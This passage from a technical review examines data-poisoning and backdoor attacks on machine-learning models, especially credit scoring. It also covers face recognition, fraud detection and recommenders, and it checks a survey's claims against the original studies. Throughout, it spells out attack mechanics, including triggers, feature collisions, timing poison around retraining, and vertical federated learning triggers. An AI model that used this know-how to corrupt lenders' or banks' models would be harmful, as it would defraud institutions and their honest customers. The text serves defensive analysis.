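and a lower score is better for the attacker. AMI, or adjusted mutual information, measures how well two groupings agree. It is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. The second term favors candidates that change few values. Sonic then picks a candidate, with better scores more likely to be chosen, and mixes its changes with those of the current one. Sometimes it also moves records toward their nearest neighbors in another group, which tends to merge the groups, or cancels changes at random. After 110 rounds it returns the best candidate it has found.

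Clustering all the data 110 times would be slow. Most of the records never change, so Sonic clusters those once and saves the result. It uses a surrogate called FISHDBC, which approximates HDBSCAN\* and can add new records to an existing clustering. Each round then adds only the altered records to the saved clustering.

Villani and colleagues compared Sonic with running the same kind of search directly on HDBSCAN\* and found that the damage was similar. When the attacker controlled 1% of the records, Sonic was on average 27 times faster on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 84 times faster on CIFAR-10. At 10%, the advantage shrank to between 8 and 10 times on MNIST and 22 times on CIFAR-10, because there were more records to add in each round. The advantage disappeared on synthetic data with fewer than about 200 features or 500 records. Many loan tables have fewer than 200 columns,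 so these speedups may not apply to a lender's data.

They also tested whether the poison worked on other clustering methods. The table below gives the AMI between the clean and poisoned groupings for poison designed on the surrogate for HDBSCAN\*. Each value could change by at most 0.2 in the smaller attacks and 0.5 in the larger ones.

| Target method | Digits, 1% of records | Digits, 10% | Newsgroups, 5% | Newsgroups, 10% |
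|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN\* | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| DBSCAN | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Single linkage | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average linkage | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Complete linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Ward's linkage | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The smaller attack on the digits ruined the groups found by the top three methods and left those of the bottom three almost untouched. (Average linkage compares the average distance between two groups, and Ward's linkage merges the pair that adds least to the spread within groups.) This difference between methods contradicts the claim by Zeng and colleagues that the disruption "remains stable across different clustering algorithms", which is part of their reason for rating the stealth of feature-level poisoning as high.

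It is also odd that the figures for DBSCAN and single linkage barely change with the size of the attack or the surrogate used to design it. Perhaps almost any disturbance makes these two methods regroup the data, in which case the careful search adds nothing. A test with random changes of the same size would have settled the question, but the tables don't include one.

*Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) extends clustering attacks to neural networks. Poisoning 10% of an image collection cut one model's accuracy on images with the trigger from 89.4% to 28.8%, and another's from 90.5% to 65.6%. The experiment applied the same strategy to each model, which is a weaker test of transfer than reusing the same poisoned data.

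### Feature collision and hidden resemblance

The best-known attack that alters inputs and keeps correct labels comes from image recognition. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a network to misclassify one particular picture, the target t, without changing that picture. They took another picture b from the class they wanted the network to choose and altered it slightly to produce a poison p:

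p = the x that minimizes ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here f(x) is the set of numbers the network computes for a picture in the layer just before its final decision. The first term makes the poison resemble the target inside the network, and the second keeps it looking like b to a person. Researchers call this a feature collision, where "features" means these internal numbers, not the input values. Suppose the target is a fish and b is a dog. An honest inspector labels the poison "dog" because it looks like one, and training shifts the network's boundary to put the poison on the dog side. Because the target is so close to the poison inside the network, it ends up on the dog side too.

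In their first experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an existing network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish, plus one poisoned picture. They repeated this for 1,099 targets and succeeded every time, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average. They attribute this success to the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than examples to fit (1,801), so it could always accommodate the poison.

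A single poisoned image failed when the whole network was retrained, because the earlier layers learned to separate it from the target. Using 50 poisoned images, each with a faint overlay of the target, succeeded about 60% of the time for birds and dogs.

The poisons in these experiments were correctly labeled pictures added to an otherwise unchanged training set, which counts as instance-level poisoning under the definitions used here. If each poison had replaced its original, the attack would have counted as feature-level.

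Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, found that feature collision was quite fragile. In a version of the original setup it worked 92% of the time. This fell to 51% when they trained the network in the usual way, with a more common optimizer and with random crops and flips of the pictures. When they mirrored the target picture left to right, it fell to 7%. Some of the supposedly clean poisons were also plainly distorted, including a cat that was no longer recognizable. They then compared several attacks under the same conditions on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data poisoned and strict limits on visible changes:

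| Attack | Success when only the last layer is retrained | Success when the whole network is trained |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | No test | 26% |

The figures in the middle column assume that the attacker has the victim's exact network. The two polytope attacks surround the target with several poisons instead of placing one next to it. Goldblum and colleagues explain that the model should then assign the whole region between the poisons to the wrong class. Witches' Brew, which does not rely on a collision, alters pictures so that training on them pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on a mislabeled target would.

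Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, averaged a 79% success rate with the Witches' Brew method on pictures of planes, much higher than the 26% in the table. Their attacker knew the type of network, whereas the 26% is an average over three types, of which the attacker had only one. The attack succeeded 94% of the time on the planes that clean models classified least consistently during training, and 47% of the time on those they classified most consistently. If the same holds for loans, borderline applicants would be the easiest to get approved.

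*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) describes an attack on numerical records used in federated learning, where several parties train a model together without pooling their data. The attacker takes 10% of the benign records and replaces a few informative features with extreme values typical of malicious records, leaving the label as "benign". The replaced values become a backdoor trigger, because the model learns to accept them and later lets through malicious records that contain them.

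Such attacks are simpler on loan data, because a repaid loan can have almost any debt ratio. An attacker who wants an applicant with a ratio of 65 approved could change the ratio on the toy lender's repaid loan from 40 to 65. This would raise the lender's cutoff only to 53.1, so the applicant would still be refused, but a more flexible model could learn that people with ratios around 65 repay. The false record would look fine until somebody compared it with the original application.

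## Instance-level poisoning with triggers and hidden tasks

Suppose the toy lender's application form asks for the purpose of the loan, and one purpose code is so rare that none of the eight past borrowers used it. An attacker uses this code as the trigger, adding three records that contain it, with debt ratios of 75, 80 and 85, all marked as repaid.

If the lender ignores the code and averages the debt ratios as before, the false records do obvious damage. The repaid average jumps from 25 to 48.6, which raises the cutoff for everyone from 50 to 61.8. But suppose the lender's model can take the code into account:

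score = 50 − debt ratio + v × z

Here z is 1 for applicants who use the rare code and 0 for everyone else, and the model approves anyone whose score is above zero. Training can fit the three false records by raising v, without moving the ordinary cutoff. With v at 40, an applicant who uses the code gets a loan at any ratio below 90. For everyone else v × z is zero, so their decisions don't change.

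### Why the ordinary rule survives

Training finds this solution because no honest record opposes it. In logistic regression, a common method in credit scoring, each record pushes the weight on a feature by an amount proportional to

(y − p) × the feature's value

where y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not, and p is the probability of repayment that the model currently predicts. The honest records all have z = 0, so they don't push v at all. A poisoned record that looks like a near-certain default, with p at 0.05, pushes v up by 0.95.

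The same record also pushes the weight on the debt ratio in the wrong direction, so a backdoor can reduce accuracy on records without the trigger. This effect fades as v grows. Once the model predicts 0.99 for the poisoned records, (y − p) is only 0.01, and the clean records pull the weight on the debt ratio back to its earlier value.

This works only if the trigger is rare. Suppose 20 honest borrowers had already used the code and 10 of them had defaulted. Three poisoned records would hardly change the default rate among the code's users. The attacker would have to add 80 poisoned records to bring that rate down to 10%.

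The trigger's effect also depends on the type of model. A linear score gives the trigger a fixed bonus, so an applicant with a debt ratio of 95 is still refused even with the code. Decision trees and neural networks can learn to ignore the debt ratio completely when the trigger is present.

### Measuring a backdoor

Most research on backdoors uses images. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes BadNets as the seminal attack. BadNets stamped a visible patch on a few training images and relabeled them. The paper lists clean accuracy and attack success rate among the most common measurements.

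The attack success rate can mislead when one outcome is much more common than the other. Imagine a lender that tests its model on 1,000 past applicants, of whom 900 repaid and 100 defaulted:

| | Approved, of the 900 who repaid | Approved, of the 100 who defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 875 | 35 |
| Poisoned model, no trigger | 874 | 36 |
| Poisoned model, trigger added | 898 | 96 |

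The clean model is right about 875 good borrowers and 65 bad ones, for an accuracy of 94%. The poisoned model's clean accuracy is 93.8%, a difference too small to notice. With the trigger, the poisoned model approves 994 of the 1,000 borrowers, an attack success rate of 99.4%. But the clean model already approves 91% of them without any trigger. Counting only the people the lender should refuse is more informative, because their approval rate rises from 35% to 96%.

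### Hiding a second task

The first of the survey's two examples that poison a fixed training set is *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021) taught image classifiers a second task without the model owner's knowledge. They regard a backdoor as a special case in which the hidden task has only one answer.

Take a model that sorts photographs into ten classes, such as airplanes, automobiles and birds, and an attacker who wants it to read handwritten digits. The attacker pairs the labels in order, so that 0 becomes "airplane" and 1 becomes "automobile", and adds pictures of digits with those labels to the training data. Since digits would stand out among the photographs, the attacker first trains another network, the Camouflager, to disguise them. It takes a digit h and a cover photograph o and produces a picture c that makes this sum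 small:

‖c − o‖ + ‖F(c) − F(h)‖

F(c) is the set of numbers that a publicly available network computes for the picture near its last layer. The first term makes the result look like the photograph, and the second makes its F values resemble the digit's. This is close to the feature collision that Shafahi and colleagues used, except that the Camouflager can disguise new pictures without a fresh search for each one. The attacker needs this later, because they must disguise each digit they want read before submitting it to the finished model. When the model outputs "automobile", the attacker translates that back to 1.

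When the two collections of pictures are similar, this version works less well, so a second version also pushes F(c) away from F(o). Salem and colleagues tried four pairings, using celebrity faces sorted into eight classes by makeup, smile and open mouth as the third collection:

| Owner's task | Hidden task | Accuracy on hidden task | Change in accuracy on owner's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | Digits | 99% | −0.5 points |
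| Faces | Digits | 99.5% | +1.2 points |
| Objects | Faces | 73.7% | −3.8 points |
| Faces | Objects | 58.6% | Negligible |

The survey quotes the first and third rows correctly. Those rows measure success at a harder task than an ordinary backdoor's, because the model has to pick the right answer out of eight or ten. The disguise also works as a kind of trigger. When Salem and colleagues submitted undisguised digits, the hijacked models got about 10% right, no better than guessing.

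However, Salem and colleagues added 40,000 disguised pictures in these experiments. That made up half of the training data for the faces model, which had 40,000 honest pictures, and 44% for the objects model, which had the usual 50,000. Zeng and colleagues define the instance-level family by its "small number of malicious instances" and rank it highest partly for its "extremely low injection budgets", but this example doesn't support the claim that such attacks need little poison.

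The attack also does a different kind of harm, because the hijacker uses somebody else's model as a free service and the owner may be blamed if that service is illegal. Salem and colleagues estimate that this saves the attacker between $0.11 and $2.44 an hour in hosting costs. The attack doesn't change decisions about ordinary customers. The hidden task can't have more possible answers than the original one, so a model that only approves or refuses could hide only a yes-or-no task. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the method carries over to image-based compliance checks, but they don't test this.

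### Triggers that people can wear

The survey's other example, Kutbi's 2025 study of face classification, used a simpler backdoor. Kutbi added a patch to training photographs and varied its position, size and shape. Zeng and colleagues report that poisoning a very small share of the photographs raised attack success close to 100% and left accuracy on clean photographs nearly unchanged. They also report that a small patch in a fixed place was a good compromise between success and visibility. They conclude that the technique "transfers directly" to face payments and account logins.

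A customer in front of a camera can't paste pixels onto their own face, though, so the trigger would have to be a real object. Dao, Doan and Wong, in *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*, tested this on a classifier that recognizes 100 people. Their attacker wants the classifier to mistake one particular person for another whenever that person wears sunglasses or a fake beard. They compared several kinds of poison, using 30 pictures for the sunglasses and 26 for the beard, which is less than 0.3% of the training set. These are the success rates when they retrained the whole network:

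| Poison | Sunglasses | Fake beard |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of the wearer with the object, labeled as the target person | 99.5% | 100% |
| The same, but with the object pasted in digitally | 17.3% | 59.5% |
| Photos of the target person with the object, labeled correctly | 0% | 0% |
| Faintly altered photos of the target person without the object, labeled correctly | 99.1% | 100% |

The first and third rows differ for the reason given earlier. A photograph of the target person already looks like the target person, so (y − p) is close to zero and the model can predict the label without the sunglasses. When a photograph of somebody else is given that label, the sunglasses are the best predictor of it. In the second row, the model learned a flat image of sunglasses that didn't resemble the real pair closely enough.

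Dao and colleagues made the altered photographs in the last row using much the same method as Witches' Brew, so that they affect training as the mislabeled ones do. Their attacker knew the type of network and edited existing pictures, so the attack is feature-level under the definitions used here. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than two points in all their tests.

Sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face. When Dao and colleagues used objects that can appear anywhere in a picture, 27 mislabeled photographs of cats with a tennis ball gave a success rate of 73%, and 30 photographs of cats with a phone gave 56%.

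### From naming faces to checking identities

A classifier like this one can only choose among the people in its training data, which is called closed-set recognition. A bank that used one would have to retrain it for every new customer. Modern identity checks are open-set instead. A network called a feature extractor turns a face into a list of numbers. The system stores this list when a customer enrolls and later accepts a face whose numbers are close enough to it. The customers don't appear in the training data, so the attacker can't link a trigger to a customer's label.

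*Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems* (Voth, Dane and colleagues, 2025) found that attacks designed for closed sets did poorly on open-set systems. It proposed a new loss function (the formula for the error that training minimizes) that helps open-set systems learn a backdoor. But the loss function is part of the training program, so an attacker who can only write to the data can't use this method.

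By contrast, Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found that poisoned data was enough in their tests on five types of feature extractor. Their attacker puts a trigger on some of the training photographs and labels them all as the same person. The extractor then gives similar numbers to any face with the trigger. An accomplice enrolls while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it can then pass as the accomplice.

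The need for an accomplice limits the attack's uses. The attack gives outsiders access to the accomplice's account, which could help several people share one verified identity, perhaps to launder money. It does not open the accounts of honest customers. Le Roux and colleagues also tried to make a face with a trigger match people who had enrolled normally, but succeeded at most 15.2% of the time.

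An attack can succeed with very few poisoned photographs. On one extractor, poisoning 0.05% of the photographs gave a success rate of at least 99.5% on each of seven test collections, but at 0.01% the rate never exceeded 4.2%. In a collection of a million photographs, those shares would be 500 and 100. The extractor was trained on batches of 1,024 photographs, so at 0.01% only about one batch in ten contained any poison. Le Roux and colleagues attribute the failure to the model forgetting the trigger between those batches.

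These figures are for the extractor alone. A complete system first has to find the face and then check that it belongs to a live person, not a printed photograph or a screen. Le Roux and colleagues multiplied the rates at which the trigger got through each stage. For a small patch on the face, in one of the 20 systems they tested, the result was

0.990 (found) × 0.205 (judged live) × 0.978 (matched) = 0.198

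so a backdoor that worked 98% of the time at its own stage worked 20% of the time overall. A wave pattern across the whole face survived 71% of the time.

The most successful attack on the same system, with a 93% success rate, poisoned the network that finds faces. When the trigger was present, this network misplaced the eyes and mouth, so the system cropped the face at an angle. The later networks had no backdoor, but they had not been trained on such crooked faces. They usually classified these faces as live and matched them with one another.

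Le Roux and colleagues also tested a real sticky note as a trigger with ten volunteers. Two people holding the note matched about 70% of the time if the photographs came from the same day, and about 20% if they came from different days, when the light had changed. Customers seldom enroll and log in under identical conditions, so the lower figure is probably the better guide for a bank.

An attacker can also backdoor the check for a live person. In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki tried to make one particular fake, a face shown on a screen, pass as live. They replaced some of the live faces in the training data with near-identical copies that carried hidden features of the fake but kept the correct label, "live". The attack had a 100% success rate on two combinations of data and detector, but only when they replaced 50% or 60%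 of the live pictures. On another combination, replacing 80% gave a 43% success rate.

Iwamatsu and colleagues call this a realistic threat, but an attacker who can replace half of a company's training pictures has more or less taken over its data collection. They also write that the detector's error rate showed "almost no change" when 50% of the pictures were replaced, but in their table it rises from 12.7% to 19.1%.

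| Study | Change to the training data | Budget | Success | Ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salem and colleagues, digits hidden in objects | Adds disguised pictures | 44% of the final set | 99% | Accuracy down 0.5 points |
| Dao and colleagues, sunglasses | Adds mislabeled photos | 30 photos, 0.3% | 99.5% | Accuracy down less than 2 points |
| Le Roux and colleagues, extractor alone | Adds a patch and relabels | 0.05% | At least 99.5% | Not given for this budget |
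| Le Roux and colleagues, extractor alone | Adds a patch and relabels | 0.01% | At most 4.2% | Not given for this budget |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues, first detector | Alters live photos | 50% of live photos | 100% | Error up from 12.7% to 19.1% |
| Iwamatsu and colleagues, second detector | Alters live photos | 60% of live photos | 100% | Error down from 2.6% to 2.0% |

The low budgets in this table all come from attacks that mislabel pictures, and a false label is easier to spot on a picture than in a loan file.

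### A lender's partner as the attacker

The closest evidence on loans comes from *Universal Adversarial Backdoor Attacks to Fool Vertical Federated Learning in Cloud-Edge Collaboration* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023). This study is separate from the 2025 recommender-system attack by Chen and colleagues. In vertical federated learning, each organization holds different features of the same people. For example, a bank might know its customers' account balances and loan outcomes, while a partner knows what they buy online.

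For each borrower, the partner sends the bank a short list of numbers computed from its own features. The bank combines these with its own, makes a prediction and compares it with the label, which the partner never sees. The bank then sends back a gradient, which shows how the partner's numbers should change to reduce the error.

In this study the partner is the attacker. It holds 42 of the 83 features in data from LendingClub, a US lending platform, and 19 of the 37 in data from Zhongyuan Bank in China. It wants to find a trigger, a fixed set of amounts it can add to its features to make defaulters look like good borrowers. To do this, it first has to know roughly who defaulted, which it can infer from the gradients. About 7% of the LendingClub borrowers defaulted. If the model gives everyone a 7% risk, its error is 0.07 for a borrower who repaid and 0.93 for one who didn't, so the gradients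 for defaulters are about 13 times as large.

The attack takes place during a single pass through the training data. The partner adds the current trigger to all its records, picks the borrowers with the largest gradients and adjusts the trigger to increase the model's error on them. The bank is training on the altered features at the same time, so the model learns from the trigger as it develops. Once the model is in use, the partner adds the finished trigger to the features of any applicant it wants to help.

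Chen and colleagues also tested a more conventional backdoor for comparison. It put a random trigger into the partner's features for 1% of the training records and relabeled those records as repaid, which a real partner couldn't do. The table shows the share of actual defaulters whom the model classed as good borrowers:

| | LendingClub | Zhongyuan |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 32.2% | 66.4% |
| Trigger in all of the partner's records for one pass, labels unchanged | 99.5% | 100% |
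| Random trigger in 1% of records, relabeled as repaid | 85.9% | 96.3% |

In every case the model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random good borrower, changed by less than 0.2 points. The survey's figure of over 90% success is therefore right for approvals. When the partner's attack instead made good borrowers look like defaulters, its success rate reached 99.3% on LendingClub and 89.7% on Zhongyuan. The Zhongyuan result for approvals overstates the attack's effect, because the clean model already missed two-thirds of the defaulters.

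It isn't clear how much of this success comes from poisoning. The partner controls half of the features when somebody applies, and false values might fool even an unpoisoned model. Chen and colleagues compare their attack with an older one that works only at the time of application, and report that it got just 1.65% of LendingClub defaulters approved, far fewer than with no attack. But each pair of the older attack's figures, one for getting people approved and one for making them look like defaulters, adds up to exactly 100%. This suggests that they ran it once, to make people look like defaulters, and scored the same run both ways. A fair test would have aimed the older attack at approval, or added the finished trigger to the inputs of an unpoisoned model.

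The LendingClub model's AUC of 96% is also suspiciously high, far above what lenders normally achieve. Its 83 features probably include information recorded after the loan was made, such as payments received. A real approval model wouldn't have those features, so a trigger that depended on them would be useless.

Zeng and colleagues classify this attack as model poisoning rather than instance-level poisoning, although the partner changes feature values and leaves the labels alone. The attack needs a great deal of access, both during and after training. The settings used for LendingClub let the trigger shift a feature by almost 7 units, or almost 7 standard deviations if the data are standardized. A simple check for implausible values might catch such a large shift, but the bank never sees the partner's features in this arrangement.

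The conventional backdoor, with its 1% budget, may be more relevant to ordinary loan files. It altered 862 LendingClub records and labeled them all as repaid, which changed only 68 labels because the other records were not defaults. Someone with write access to the whole file could do this without any knowledge of the model. This would mean editing both features and labels, a combination that has no separate family, but adding 862 invented records might work similarly.

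### When the attacker can only borrow

Poisoning is harder for an attacker who can only take out loans. The most effective poisoned record describes a borrower who looks certain to default, carries the trigger and repays. But a lender refuses such applicants, and because of selective labels, a refused applicant never becomes a training record.

If the lender refuses anyone with a predicted risk above 10%, every borrower it accepts has a predicted repayment probability p of at least 0.90, so a repaid loan with the trigger pushes the trigger's weight by at most 0.10. A false record written directly into the file, with p at 0.05, pushes it by 0.95. With repaid loans alone, the weight would still grow, because no honest record opposes it, but much more slowly. An attacker limited to accepted borrowers would do best to begin with those just inside the cutoff, wait for the lender to retrain and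 then send in slightly riskier ones.

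## Instance-level poisoning through repeated retraining

An attacker can raise the toy lender's cutoff just by borrowing and repaying. With the cutoff at 50, the attacker starts with a borrower whose debt ratio is 49. After that loan is repaid, the lender retrains, which raises the repaid average from 25 to 29.8 and the cutoff from 50 to 52.4. A borrower at 52 now qualifies, and that loan, once repaid, raises the cutoff to 54.25. A third loan, at 54, raises it to 55.71. An inspector would find three real loans with true debt ratios and correct labels.

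The steps get smaller (2.4, then 1.85, then 1.46) because the lender keeps all its old loans, so each new one counts for less in the average. Waiting for retraining between loans hardly helps at this scale. Three loans at 49, all sent before the first retraining, would have raised the cutoff to 55.14, only 0.57 points lower than with retraining after each loan.

In a longer attack, waiting for the model to retrain between loans matters much more. A hundred loans sent together, all just below 50, would raise the cutoff to about 62, and no single batch of any size could raise it past 62.5. If the attacker instead sent a hundred loans one at a time, each just below the latest cutoff, it would reach about 70, and the limit would be 75, the average for the defaulted loans.

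The attacker has to know when the lender retrains, because an applicant at 52 who applies too early gets refused. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020) describes the same two difficulties in factories and power plants, where each poisoned measurement must get past the detector and an attacker who doesn't know the training schedule has to inject the poison several times.

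Defaults by honest borrowers can also partly reverse the attack. With the cutoff at 55.71, the lender starts approving people it used to refuse, and some of them default. One default at 53 would lower the average for defaulted borrowers to 70.6 and the cutoff to 53.5, undoing more than a third of the attacker's progress. But such a default can take months to appear.

### Training only on recent loans

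Many lenders give recent loans more weight, because the economy and their customers change. Suppose the toy lender keeps only its four latest repaid loans and its four latest defaults, and that it made the original repaid loans in the order 10, 20, 30, 40. Each new repaid loan now pushes out the oldest one:

| Retraining | New loan, all history kept | Cutoff | New loan, latest four kept | Cutoff |
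|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 50 | | 50 |
| First | 49 | 52.4 | 49 | 54.9 |
| Second | 52 | 54.25 | 54 | 59.1 |
| Third | 54 | 55.71 | 59 | 62.75 |

Three loans now move the cutoff more than twice as far. This lender also recovers faster. If the attacker stops and the next four repaid loans have ratios of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the cutoff returns to 50. The lender that keeps all its data never drops the three poisoned loans, but honest loans dilute their effect. After another 100 honest repaid loans with an average ratio of 25, its cutoff would be 50.4.

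### The evidence for drift in credit scoring

In their survey, Zeng and colleagues base their claim about drift in credit scoring on a 2024 conference paper, *Effectiveness Evaluation of Black-Box Data Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Models*, by Zhan, Zhang and Zhou. Zhan and colleagues generated 200 artificial points with two features and trained a small neural network on 100 of them. They then repeatedly updated the network with five malicious points at a time, and its decision boundary moved. The paper contains no credit data and mentions finance only as a possible application, with illegal transfers as the example.

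They report these results:

| Rounds of poisoning | "Attack result" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.21% |
| 10 | 0.73% |
| 15 | 30% |

Zeng and colleagues call these figures misclassification rates, but the original never defines "attack result". They can't be simple error rates on the generated points, because an error rate on the 100 test points would be a whole percentage, and one on all 200 points would be a multiple of 0.5%. An average over many runs could produce 0.21%, but the paper doesn't mention repeated runs. If the decimals are fractions, meaning 21% and 73%, the last result of 30% is a drop. The 30% could also be a misprint for 3.0%, which would continue the trend more smoothly, but this is a guess.

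The experiment also favors the attacker. Each update trained the network on the five malicious points alone, with no legitimate data to move the boundary back. After 15 rounds the attacker had supplied 75 points, compared with 100 in the original training set. A bank's new data would come almost entirely from honest customers. Zhan and colleagues describe the attack as black-box, but they don't explain how the attacker chose the points without seeing the boundary.

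Zeng and colleagues add that such an attack could shift a credit model's thresholds "while headline accuracy appears stable". The experiment has no separate measure of accuracy on ordinary inputs, so it can't support this claim.

### Retraining a bank's fraud detector

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023), which the survey cites only in passing, provides better financial evidence. It simulated two months of attacks on a bank's fraud detector. The data were about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank, plus enough artificial frauds to make about 1% of the transfers fraudulent. The detector retrained every week or every two weeks and gave recent transfers more weight, so a six-month-old transfer counted 37% as much as a new one.

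The attacker has infected the devices of 30 customers and can send money from their accounts. Before sending a transfer, the attacker tests it on a surrogate model and lowers the amount if the model flags it. If the bank's detector accepts the transfer, the bank records it as legitimate and later retrains the detector on it. The attacker then tries larger amounts. If the detector catches one, the bank protects that customer and the attacker loses access to the account.

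Paladini and colleagues tried this on six kinds of detector. An attacker who knew nothing about the detector stole between €42,000 and €350,000 on average, depending on the detector and how fast the attacker raised the amounts. The detectors eventually caught a fraud against 54% to 91% of the victims. An attacker with full knowledge was never caught and stole up to €1.03 million.

It isn't clear how much of this came from poisoning. Many of the detector's inputs compare a transfer with the customer's own history, such as the average amount over the past 30 days. An accepted fraud raises that average at once, so the next large transfer looks less unusual even if the model never changes. Separating the two effects would have required a detector that didn't retrain. Paladini and colleagues compared only weekly with fortnightly retraining, and mostly found little difference. The exception was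 a neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, where losses were €729,000 to €914,000 with weekly retraining and €461,000 to €555,000 with fortnightly. Retraining probably helped the attacker in that case, at least.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) argues that poisoning is impractical in fraud detection, because even many fraudsters working in parallel could hardly add enough transactions to affect a model that processes huge numbers every day. In the simulation by Paladini and colleagues, the accepted frauds made up only one or two in every 10,000 transactions when the attacker had no knowledge of the detector. The two papers may not conflict, because the frauds could succeed without changing the model much if the attacker gained mostly by changing the victims' histories.

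Paladini and colleagues also tested a defense. At each retraining, the bank makes artificial frauds by altering real transfers, then adds the ones that fool its current model to the training data, labeled as fraud. This reduced losses in most cases but raised the number of false alarms by between 13% and 83%.

The attack would be harder against a lender. The bank in the simulation labels any transfer its detector accepts as "legitimate", so a successful fraud automatically gets a false label. A loan is labeled "repaid" only if the attacker makes the payments.

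### Forged users in a recommender

Some attackers try to invent records that look real. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, which the survey includes in this family, the attacker adds fake users to a cloud-service recommender to make one service rank higher. The recommender predicts how well each service will work for each user and recommends the best ones.

Random fake users would be easy to spot because real users' measurements follow patterns. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attack first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the table of users and services into a much shorter description, keeping the main patterns, and can expand it again. A diffusion model is then trained to remove noise that has been added to real descriptions. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce new descriptions that resemble the real ones. An extra training term favors fake users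 who would push the chosen service up the ranking.

With a budget of 10%, the attack raised HR@50 by about 127% for one type of recommender. HR@50 is a hit rate, which here reflects how often the chosen service appears in a user's top 50 recommendations. The increase is relative, and the survey doesn't give the starting value, so the rate could have risen from 1% to 2.3% or from 40% to 91%.

The method for making plausible records could carry over to lending, because income, debt and employment also follow patterns, and a forger with write access to a loan file would want invented borrowers to fit them. Without that access, an attacker could not insert these records the way fake users are added to a recommender. A recommender accepts data from anyone who opens an account, and the fake users supply the measurements themselves, but an invented borrower has to pass the lender's identity checks,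 get approved and repay.

The effect on the model may also differ. Most users try only a few services, so a handful of fake users can make up much of the evidence about a little-used one, while a large lender usually has many honest loans near its cutoff. Zeng and colleagues suggest applying this attack to recommendations of investment products and rankings of merchants, but don't extend it to approvals.

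### A quiet phase before sudden damage

The drift described so far does its harm gradually, so someone may notice it. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, looked for a way to do all the damage in one step. Their attacker first prepares the model over many updates without reducing its accuracy much, then ruins it with a single further update.

To see how this works, take one ordinary training step on a batch of data. It changes the model's error on test data approximately as follows:

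error after = error before − β × (g_test · g_batch)

Here β is the step size, and g_test and g_batch are the gradients of the error on the test data and on the batch. The product of the two gradients is positive if they point in similar directions. They normally do, so learning from the batch also reduces the error on the test data. During the quiet phase, the attacker moves the parameters to values where accuracy is still good but the two gradients point in opposite directions. Training on the next batch then makes the model worse, even if that batch contains no poisoned data.

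In the best-known result, an image classifier's accuracy was 82.09% after 1,000 quiet updates, and a single update on clean data then cut it to 27.66%. But the experiment simulated federated learning, and the attacker altered the gradients that participants send in rather than their data. Attacks that altered only the images did much less damage. A single poisoned batch lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and the strongest attack with a quiet phase lowered it by 11. Another version lowered it by 12, but it also changed a training setting, which someone who only supplies data can't do. When only 10% of the images in each batch were altered, accuracy fell by between 2 and 6 points.

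The attacker also needs to see the model's parameters at every update. This is possible in federated learning, where participants share the model, but an ordinary borrower doesn't have that access. The attack also depends on the order of the data, so a lender that shuffles all its data and trains a new model from scratch would disrupt it. An attacker who wants loans has little use for a broken model, which the lender would probably replace.

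### How long a backdoor lasts

According to the survey's comparison table, biases from instance-level poisoning "survive multi-round updates". Zhan and colleagues' experiment can't support this claim because their attacker adds new poison in every round. They note in their literature review that a federated model may recover significantly if the attacker pauses for several rounds.

*On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (Li, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) tested how long backdoors last after the poisoning ends. Li and colleagues planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 10% of the data once, then updated the models with clean images that changed a little each time. For instance, handwritten digits were rotated by another 4 degrees per update. The updates used fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on new data. They counted how many of the next 14 updates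 a backdoor survived with a success rate above 50%.

All three types of backdoor that Li and colleagues tested faded, while accuracy on ordinary images held steady. Backdoors planted in the original training usually lasted longer than those planted in a later update. More obvious triggers also lasted longer, so an attacker has to trade stealth for persistence. Backdoors faded sooner when the clean data changed faster. Adding more poison made a backdoor last longer up to a point, after which it disappeared sooner, and Li and colleagues don't have a full explanation for this. When they made the training steps rise to a large size and then shrink during each update, most backdoors disappeared after a single update, with almost no loss of accuracy. Continued poisoning made backdoors last longer.

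They also prove that fine-tuning on clean data removes a backdoor if the error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction from a single lowest point. The model then ends up near that point wherever it started. If the curvature is at least σ for both the clean and the poisoned data, the proof gives

steps needed = αγ / (εσ)

where α is the share of poisoned data, γ limits how sharply the poisoned data's error can curve, and ε is how close the model has to get to the clean one. Doubling the share of poison doubles the number of steps.

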